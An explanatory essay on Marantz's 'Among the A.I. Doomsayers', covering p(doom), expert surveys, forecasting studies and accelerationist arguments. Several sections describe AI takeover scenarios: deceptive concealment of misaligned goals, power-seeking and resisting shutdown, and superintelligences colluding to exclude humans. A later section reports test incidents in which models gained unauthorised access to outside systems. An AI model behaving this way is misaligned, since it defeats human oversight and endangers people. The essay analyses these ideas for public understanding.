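# Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" (The New Yorker, 2024)

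## What is the article, and whom does it describe?

Andrew Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024) is a magazine feature about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who disagree over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will transform human life for the better or end it. The New Yorker published it online on 11 March 2024, according to the website of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk. The magazine printed it in the 18 March issue as "O.K., Doomer". That title plays on "OK, boomer", a retort younger people used to dismiss their elders around 2019, and "doomer", a word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. "Doomer" is often used mockingly, though some people apply it to themselves.

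This account relies on published descriptions of the article, not on its text. The fullest is *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), a September post on the blog Laskenlog, which approaches the subject as a general reader would. The others are shorter. On the day the article came out, Agustín Covarrubias shared it in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a message board for one of the communities the article covers. Zvi Mowshowitz gave it two sentences in *AI #55* (2024), an issue of a weekly AI newsletter. SamECircle reviewed it along with the rest of that week's magazine in *Last Week's New Yorker Review* (2024).

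### The author

Marantz has been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 2011, according to PEN America's *Andrew Marantz*. Before he turned to AI, he was best known for *Antisocial* (2019), a book about online extremists and the technology companies that gave them an audience. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, says he spent several years reporting among the entrepreneurs who built social media and the conspiracy theorists, white supremacists and trolls who learned to exploit it.

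Marantz reported from the places where his subjects gathered. According to The Nation's review, the book opens with about fifty pages at the DeploraBall, a party for Donald Trump's supporters on the night before the 2017 inauguration. Later that year, Marantz sat in on a meeting at the discussion site Reddit while employees chose 109 forums to ban. The sociologist Paul Starr, who reviewed the book for The American Prospect, credited him with an impressive talent for drawing people out. Both reviewers were less satisfied with the explanation the portraits were meant to support. Starr thought the book lacked an account of Fox, Breitbart and the other large right-wing media organisations. The Nation's reviewer thought its close attention to individuals repeatedly obscured the structures of power and ownership behind them.

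Like the book, the AI article sets two groups side by side, one of them full of confidence in technology. SamECircle recognised in it Marantz's habit of presenting people he regards as extremists plainly and without visible comment. The book's thesis may also help explain his interest in this subculture. Marantz argued there that a change in how people talk is a change in who they are, and the people he met in the Bay Area had developed their own vocabulary. He has since returned to AI with Ronan Farrow in a 16,000-word investigation of Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. The two reporters discussed it with the law professor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare.

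### Two camps and their vocabulary

According to the summary on Laskenlog, "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" is about a subculture of AI researchers, most of them in Berkeley, California, who argue over whether AI will "elevate or exterminate humanity". The pessimists call themselves "AI safetyists" or "decelerationists", or "AI doomers" when they feel especially gloomy. Their opponents, the "techno-optimists" or "effective accelerationists", want people to build AI faster and see the fear of extinction as the obstacle. They look forward to interstellar travel and the end of disease, provided that the pessimists don't hold back AI development.

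Members of this subculture ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability each assigns to a catastrophe caused by AI. They use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a machine that can do any cognitive task a person can, and "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. "Alignment" means making an AI system's aims fit what people intend or value. This shorthand is less convenient in public argument than among friends. Schneier on Security, the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, carried a complaint that the factions in the AI debate use "coded language" and tend to present their own views as though no others existed.

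The names of the camps do not reliably indicate what people believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump were calling the whole AI safety community "doomers". That community's newer allies include people who do not share its most extreme fears.

Marantz counted "a few hundred people" who work full time on preventing an AI catastrophe, some by advising governments or companies and others by doing technical research. Their concern has since reached a far larger audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views. Two months later, the programme notes for The New Yorker's radio show, WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year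 of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, included human extinction among the fears that people had "discussed constantly" that year.

These accounts name only a few of the people in the article. Mowshowitz, who knows the scene well, called the piece "largely a profile of Katja Grace", and her website lists it among her press coverage. Grace is a researcher who has run surveys of AI experts since 2016. The results of her 2023 survey, which some 2,700 researchers answered, had prompted a burst of headlines about human extinction two months before the article appeared. Her best-known work measures opinion outside the subculture, which made her an unusual guide to it. The Laskenlog summary does not mention her, which suggests that a newcomer can read the article as a description of factions while an insider reads it as a portrait of a colleague. Covarrubias also names Paul Crowley, who appears in the piece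 and published a response to it.

People who belong to neither camp get very little space in the descriptions. SamECircle objected to this, arguing that doomers and accelerationists both assume AI is enormously powerful and that Marantz doesn't question this assumption. The largest group outside the two camps works in what its members call AI ethics, the study of harms that AI already causes or is about to cause. Michael Reilly (2024), then managing editor of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, made their case in a newsletter two days before Marantz's article went online. He pointed to a scoring system for subsidised housing in Los Angeles and to software that Wisconsin uses to predict which pupils will drop out. Reilly wrote that systems like these were already hurting people, while talk of the end times drew attention away from them. Relations between AI ethics and AI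 safety had been tense for some years, partly because the two compete for the attention of the same journalists and lawmakers.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and the AI safety field

In his two sentences, Mowshowitz names AI safety, rationalism and effective altruism as the article's subjects. The three communities overlap heavily in Berkeley, but they began separately, and a person can belong to one without the others.

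The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the online forum he founded in 2009. Its members study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to correct for it. They habitually assign explicit probabilities to their beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in, which is why asking about someone's p(doom) can be ordinary conversation at a rationalist party. Yudkowsky's main subject was the danger of superintelligent AI, so many people who came to the forum for advice on clear thinking stayed to read about alignment.

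The technologist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 popularised the idea of "the Singularity", a point at which machine intelligence outruns our own, probably enlarged the audience for this concern rather than starting it. Yudkowsky had helped to found a research institute devoted to superintelligent AI in 2000. *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that is critical of him, also places him on the mailing list of the Extropians, an older circle of transhumanists (people who hope to improve the human condition radically through technology). *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), a sceptical paper, instead begins the history with Kurzweil and has Yudkowsky and LessWrong take up the problem of alignment afterwards. It argues that their ideas spread because few intellectuals published a rebuttal.

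The Extropian connection also suggests that the two camps in Marantz's article are more closely related than their conclusions imply. The Extropians were optimists about technology with a strong libertarian streak, and their official reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Today's accelerationists would find much of this appealing, yet the Extropian mailing list also included Yudkowsky, now one of the most prominent doomers. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly treats LessWrong as one of many "hubs" in a single networked culture, in which accelerationism is another important node.

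The effective altruism movement has a different starting point. It uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and much of its early work compared charities, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria. The movement came to AI through longtermism, a view that gives priority to humanity's long-term future and that the philosopher William MacAskill did much to popularise. If the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may be worth more than a large improvement in the present. Someone who accepts that reasoning and finds Yudkowsky's warnings plausible has grounds for making AI a top priority. Many effective altruists accept neither and continue to work on global health or animal welfare.

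Finally, AI safety is a field of work whose practitioners test AI models for dangerous behaviour, study what happens inside them, look for better training methods and draft policy. They work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. Rationalists and effective altruists supplied many of the field's early recruits and much of its money. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews that the research organisation FAR.AI published two months after Marantz's article, people in the field discussed their movement's mistakes. Common answers were that it had been too insular, had relied too much on theoretical argument and had put people off with weird or extreme views. Some also thought it had helped to start a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. The interviewees reached no consensus, and the interviewer warned that they might not represent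 the movement as a whole.

A dispute in the week of the article shows how readily outsiders treated these groups as one. According to a press report that Mowshowitz quoted, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, were threatening to resign because the agency planned to give Paul Christiano a senior role in its new AI Safety Institute. They reportedly objected that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the agency's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Mowshowitz doubted that there was a real crisis. Christiano's defenders pointed to his technical record. He had done much to make reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, useful in practice. He became the institute's head of AI safety that spring.

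### The setting in early 2024

Few readers of The New Yorker would have been interested in all of this two years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and its fluency made AGI seem close to people who had never thought about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a twenty-two-word statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it. The Columbia Journalism Review explained a week later that the statement was short because the signatories disagreed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it, and because Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, feared that a long list of remedies would dilute the message.

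The statement made the doomers' concern respectable, but it was also open to obvious criticism, since some of the signatories were building the technology they warned about. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared them to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, which she said included data theft and wasteful energy use. John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more welcoming and thought such warnings useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously and begin to manage them.

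In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect the following January, interpreted the affair as a clash between doomers on the board and accelerationists who opposed them. The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with its members, but Zuckerman's interpretation introduced the two camps' names to readers who had no other reason to know them.

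The quarrels had intensified by the time Marantz's article appeared. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, as Mowshowitz noted the week before in *AI #54* (2024). On Twitter, two prominent venture capitalists, Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen, were arguing over whether OpenAI should make its code public. Khosla thought that giving very sophisticated AI to anyone who might misuse it would endanger national security, and the argument soon turned to comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Reilly pointed out that both men were investors in OpenAI.

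## What does p(doom) measure, and how is the catastrophe supposed to happen?

The term p(doom) borrows its notation from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used it first, in a LessWrong comment in May 2009, and for over a decade it remained shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers. It reached a general audience in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public about AI.

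The term p(doom) is less precise than its notation suggests. People who state a p(doom) often don't specify what counts as doom, by when it has to happen, or what they are assuming about future AI. Two people can therefore give the same number and mean different things.

### Conditions, outcomes and dates

Marantz defined the term conditionally. According to the blog post *New Yorker article on AI debate*, his p(doom) is the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, deliberately or by accident, if it does become smarter than people. An overall estimate also has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds such AI. If only smarter-than-human AI could cause doom, then:

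overall p(doom) = P(smarter-than-human AI) × P(doom, given such AI)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build smarter-than-human AI this century, and a 20% chance of doom if they do. The researcher's p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A colleague who thinks such AI has only a 10% chance of being built, but would certainly kill everyone, also has a p(doom) of 10%. Although their numbers match, only the researcher could think the benefits of building such AI are worth the risk.

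Bengio's July 2023 estimate of 20% had roughly this form. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Anyone who reasons like this has to raise their p(doom) when AI progresses faster than they expected, even if their view of the danger has not changed.

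The Laskenlog post shows how easily a newcomer can misunderstand p(doom). It quotes Marantz's definition, then says that a common answer to "What's your p(doom)?" is the moment when AI achieves AGI. That answer gives a time, but p(doom) is a percentage, and someone who expects AGI next year may have a low one.

P(doom) estimates differ in the outcomes they cover as much as in their conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. The same review lists Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. Hinton explained the difference in June 2024, saying that his own impression was above 50% but that he lowered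 it to 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10–25%, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him describing something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Existential catastrophe, no stated period |
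| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher (October 2026) | 50% | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | Above 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
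| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist (2024) | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe, no stated period |

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to "AISN #81" (September 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, he said his estimate was a personal one and judged current models low-risk. His figure is lower than Yudkowsky's, but it covers only extinction within ten years.

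In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think doom is all but certain once superintelligence exists, so the overall probability of doom depends on whether people build it. That is why they want governments to stop people from building it.

### What the surveys found

Katja Grace's survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gives a broader picture than a list of famous names. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The team divided three questions about extinction among the respondents to see how much the wording mattered.

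In the most general question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was also 5% and the mean was 14.4%. For another version, limited to catastrophes that result from a human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

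These answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should not have the higher answer. Nearly all respondents also answered a question that told them to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. They gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a mean probability of 9%, well below the 16.2% from the question without that assumption. The assumption should, if anything, raise the estimated risk. Grace and colleagues treat the influence of wording as evidence against the accuracy of such forecasts. They mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

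The survey is better evidence that concern is widespread among AI researchers than that the risk is 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. But answers to the general question varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

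Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, before the event began. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled researchers had had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This may be because studying the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

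Kauk put Grace's general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doubts that these are independent judgements, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers probably repeat what people have already written, including Grace's results, and understate how much those people disagree.

### From misaligned goals to extinction

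People with a high p(doom) usually have a particular sequence of events in mind. The version here comes from their own writing, not from Marantz's article.

The scenario begins with a machine whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and they cannot be sure what it has learned to pursue. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When Grace and colleagues summarised his argument for their respondents, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. A sufficiently capable system might also hide the mismatch by behaving well while people could still correct it.

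The argument that an AI with odd goals would try to take over relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody interferes with it or switches it off. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use more computers, and it couldn't prove anything after a shutdown. It would therefore have some of the same reasons to seek power as a malicious system. If AI were by then doing much of AI research, its abilities might also grow too quickly for people to respond.

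An AI could kill people without aiming to. Bostrom observed that people are made of useful, "conveniently located atoms" and depend on many other resources nearby. Yudkowsky had written earlier that an AI could have a use for your atoms without either loving or hating you. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted in March 2024, Yudkowsky suggested that self-replicating factories running on fusion power could give off enough waste heat to kill everyone. He also expected a superintelligence to kill people deliberately, perhaps with engineered bacteria, if it wanted to prevent them from launching nuclear weapons or building a rival.

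One objection is that there may be many powerful AI systems, which could keep one another in check. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, made this case to Yudkowsky that same week. He argued that much power-seeking is harmless, as when someone builds a company that also benefits its customers, and that the danger is predatory power-seeking. If there are many AIs, he said, each has reason to uphold the rule of law so that the others cannot prey on it.

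Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would make a pact, but only with one another. They could agree to respect the property of every party with the power to bargain, and they would gain by leaving humans out, since humans could not stop them from taking human property. He also thought that the natural way to enforce such a pact would exclude people. Superintelligences might inspect one another's source code, or jointly build another superintelligence that they all trusted to divide the gains, but humans have no code to show and could not check anyone else's. An AI that shared human values could bargain for a share on our behalf, but Yudkowsky thought it absurd to build many systems in the hope that some would turn out that way, and compared this to a medieval king ordering a hundred flying machines and expecting one of them to be an Airbus.

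The argument is strongest if several systems surpass humans at about the same time. Barnett's reply that a gradual transition would go differently has some merit. If AI systems develop within existing laws and markets, they may come to depend on those institutions, and dismantling them would put each system at risk from the others. Yudkowsky also assumes that superintelligences could tell from one another's code whether they can be trusted, which nobody can yet do for today's large neural networks.

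Some people who worry about AI do not expect a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a future in which the economy, the state and other systems each drift away from human control. If the loss of control became permanent, it could count as doom under Grace's general question, even if nobody died.

### Why 80 hours of argument changed so little

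On the day the article went online, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The report tries to find out why informed people disagree so much. It describes an "adversarial collaboration" held in April and May 2023, in which opponents try to understand each other and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

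The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two were domain experts. All eleven sceptics had previously put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Most of the concerned group came through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, or the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

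The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously.

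Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. They also agreed that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics expected the remaining tasks, especially physical ones, to stay beyond AI for a long time, and saw no compelling reason why AI would develop goals that led to extinction. The concerned group answered that an AI could act through computer systems, or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

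The groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each group's median answers, which do not add up exactly because each median was calculated separately.

| When a severely bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned group | Sceptics |
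|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

A p(doom) with no date attached would hide most of this disagreement.

The most ridiculed answer also concerned timing. The researchers asked participants by what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

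Yudkowsky took this to mean that the sceptics did not expect AI to start driving events until 2450, and that the experts had failed to change their minds. Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, wrote in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) that the question was about when AIs would become more powerful than humans. Mowshowitz commented that nobody who expected such a date could be serious.

Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, objected to these summaries in the comments on Mowshowitz's newsletter. He pointed out that the statement requires AI to have the kind of power over people that people have over chimpanzees, which is much more than influence over events. He also said that the organisers asked for the date only once, so nobody could know whether the discussion had changed it. Sanders thought 2450 was easier to defend than 2045, given the possibility of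 slow progress, successful alignment, regulation, and wars that set technology back. Mowshowitz edited his account and conceded that the wording made the answer more reasonable, though he still thought "never" would be more coherent. Three of the eleven sceptics had answered "Never".

The summaries were therefore unfair to the sceptics, but the study is only weak evidence that the arguments for AI risk are bad. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed. Sanders replied that their failure to change their minds was still informative, since closer study might have exposed flaws in their reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few points.

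The institute's 2022 tournament provides a small test of how accurate superforecasters and experts are about AI. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more, but accuracy about mathematics doesn't guarantee accuracy about extinction. Superforecasters do consider serious harm from AI likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and experts gave 62%.

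### The charge that nobody can test the story

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025, when he, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that such stories of doom are unfalsifiable. Good behaviour from today's models does not seem to count against these stories, because a believer can always say that AI will turn dangerous only when it is strong enough to get away with it.

Yudkowsky has often answered doubts about the details by comparing the problem to chess. Nobody can say which moves a far stronger program will use to beat a novice, but the result is easy to predict. This is a fair reply to people who demand an exact scenario, but it is less helpful against the charge of unfalsifiability, because our confidence about chess comes from having seen such programs win many games.

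A better reply is that parts of the story can be tested. Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast whether, by 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If no group reported such a finding by then, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23%. The change is small partly because most of them did not expect the finding by 2030.

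The same study gives Barnett and his co-authors some support. Participants often disagreed about whether a piece of evidence made catastrophe more or less likely, and a theory is hard to test if its supporters cannot say in advance what would count against it. One concerned participant would have become slightly less worried if a leading model proved capable of deceiving human experts over a sustained period. When the researchers asked about explosive economic growth by 2070, ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no difference.

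But sceptics could be just as hard to persuade. Seven of the nine who answered said their forecasts would stay the same if leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. Barnett's expectation that AIs would uphold the rule of law is also a prediction about systems that do not yet exist. The writer David Chapman concluded from the study that nobody involved responded to evidence or argument, and that all predictions about AI were therefore meaningless. Mowshowitz disagreed. He reasoned that someone who expects to be persuaded should change their mind at once, so people who hear roughly the arguments they expected have no reason to change their forecasts. Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record by then should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

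## What do the accelerationists answer?

The sceptics in that study thought a catastrophe unlikely. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) go further and regard the fear of extinction as itself a danger, because it could slow AI down.

### From a joke to a manifesto

The movement began on Twitter in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's name was a joke at the expense of effective altruism. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in a March 2023 conversation with other accelerationists, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a company called Extropic.

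In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Verdon argues from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and turn it into entropy. Living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy. He describes companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the organisations that use them best. Verdon concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilisation.

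His case against central control relies on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he states roughly as:

rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

A population adapts faster when its members differ more, because selection has more variation to act on. Verdon applies this to the economy and infers that regulators slow progress when they limit what people may try. He adds that regulators rely on models simple enough for humans to understand, and he thinks such models cannot capture anything as chaotic as a society.

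But in biology "fitness" means success at reproducing, and what spreads is not always good for people. The thermodynamic argument has the same problem, because it describes what tends to happen, not what anyone should want. To illustrate this, a commenter on Verdon's post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to nourish younger life.

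Verdon does not insist that humans survive. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he calls himself a post-humanist who expects minds to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, brought accelerationism to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and he put Beff Jezos first in its list of "patron saints". Andreessen shares Verdon's view of the market as a form of intelligence, but he wants technology to serve people and believes they will always be its masters. Doomers can argue with Andreessen about facts, since he also wants humanity to survive, but their disagreement with Verdon is partly about whether humanity has to survive.

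### "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives"

Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics, and that letting people die by holding it back is "a form of murder". His economic argument uses economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. If the other 98% goes to everyone else, a slowdown mostly hurts the public. His main precedent is nuclear power. He blames the limited spread of civilian reactors on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until its makers can show it is safe.

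People who worry about extinction reply that a delay would postpone AI's benefits, while extinction would prevent them. They mostly accept that these benefits will be large. Mowshowitz, for example, opened the newsletter in which he mentioned Marantz's article with long sections on useful things people were doing with language models.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would cost 6 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it reduced the probability of extinction by:

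6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

Someone who shares Bengio's 20% estimate could easily believe that another year of safety research would achieve that. But if the whole risk is below 0.01%, as LeCun believes, even eliminating it would save fewer than 800,000 lives on average, which is not enough. So Andreessen's conclusion follows only if p(doom) is very low or if delay doesn't reduce it.

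A pause by careful developers might let careless ones catch up. The Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that accelerationists founded to oppose "escalating panic" about AI, applies this argument to countries in its manifesto, warning that America is never more than ten years from losing its technological lead. Advocates of a pause usually answer that governments would have to agree on one together, which would be hard to negotiate and enforce.

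### "Their fears are unwarranted"

Andreessen says almost nothing about why AI could not escape human control. He lists "existential risk" first among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside sustainability and tech ethics, and promises to explain to frightened people that they are mistaken. The Alliance for the Future at least offers the historical argument that people once wanted to stop electricity, cars, aeroplanes and vaccines too.

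That record is a good reason to ask for evidence before restricting a technology, but a weaker one for confidence about AI, because none of those inventions could pursue its own goals, and people can only look back on technologies they survived. Verdon answers "AGI alarmists" directly, saying that more intelligent systems will spread because they are better at finding and using resources. Yudkowsky would agree with that prediction, and it is much of what worries him.

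In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in controlled evaluations, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. These incidents make it harder to argue that AI systems only do what their developers intend, but they don't show that a model would try to take over or could succeed.

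Evan Hubinger of Anthropic drew a similar distinction that September. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that he was not worried about current models but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This will reassure an accelerationist who asks for evidence from existing systems more than it will someone who worries about future ones.

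### Who gains from regulation?

The accelerationists' argument about power has appealed to many people who do not share their optimism. Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that central planners never know enough, because knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. He also opposes regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The Alliance for the Future applies these ideas to AI policy by opposing licences and new agencies. It wants the law to punish harmful acts such as fraud, whatever tool the criminal used. It also favours open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

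The worry about capture is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot. But punishing people afterwards works best against those who choose to do harm and expect to be caught. It does little about accidents, and nothing about one that leaves no survivors. Open models pose a related problem, because a developer who releases one cannot take it back. Mowshowitz discusses them under the heading "Open Model Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This".

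Power can also become concentrated without regulation. The Alliance itself notes that the hardware to train one large language model can cost tens of millions of dollars. By March 2024, Mistral, a French company known for its open models, had begun to keep some models closed, which Mowshowitz put down to "ordinary, boring business reasons". Many safety advocates share the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power but disagree with them about the remedy. They worry that whoever controls the most capable AI will gain far more power than any licensing scheme could give them.

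### What the camps have in common

In his January 2024 essay, Zuckerman traced both camps to the same set of ideas. He used the acronym TESCREAL, which the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres meant it as a criticism, but Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList".

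Zuckerman thought that doomers and accelerationists both sincerely believe their choices could affect countless future people. Doomers want to make sure those people exist, and accelerationists want to give them cures and wealth sooner. He recommended humility, because people are often bad at solving problems far from their own experience. He would rather both groups thought about the lasting effects of existing AI systems, such as the American and British bias in the text companies train them on.

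His account explains the grand tone on both sides better than it explains the fear of extinction. The calculation above counts only people alive today, so a person with a high p(doom) doesn't need longtermism to be alarmed. Similarly, someone who wants a cure for a sick parent can favour faster AI without caring about the distant future.

### The argument over lobbying money

By March 2024 the two camps were competing for influence in Washington. Brian Chau directed the Alliance for the Future, and Verdon sat on its board. In its manifesto, the group warns of a "well-funded opposition" with "billions of dollars in backing". Mowshowitz thought the manifesto less unfair than he had expected from Chau, but complained that the group did not consider a single argument against its position.

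Yudkowsky publicly asked how much AI companies and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz were spending on lobbying. He had heard "hundreds of millions" of dollars. Chau responded with claims about the safety side's funding that Yudkowsky said were false. A figure of $569 million for the first nine months of 2023 also circulated, and it immediately surprised commenters.

They were right to doubt it as a measure of lobbying on AI. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* reports that the five largest technology companies spent $55.5 million in those nine months on all issues, including AI. Anthropic spent $210,000, and OpenAI reported no lobbying. A total ten times what those five companies spent makes sense only if it covers the entire lobbying budgets of hundreds of organisations that mentioned AI among other subjects.

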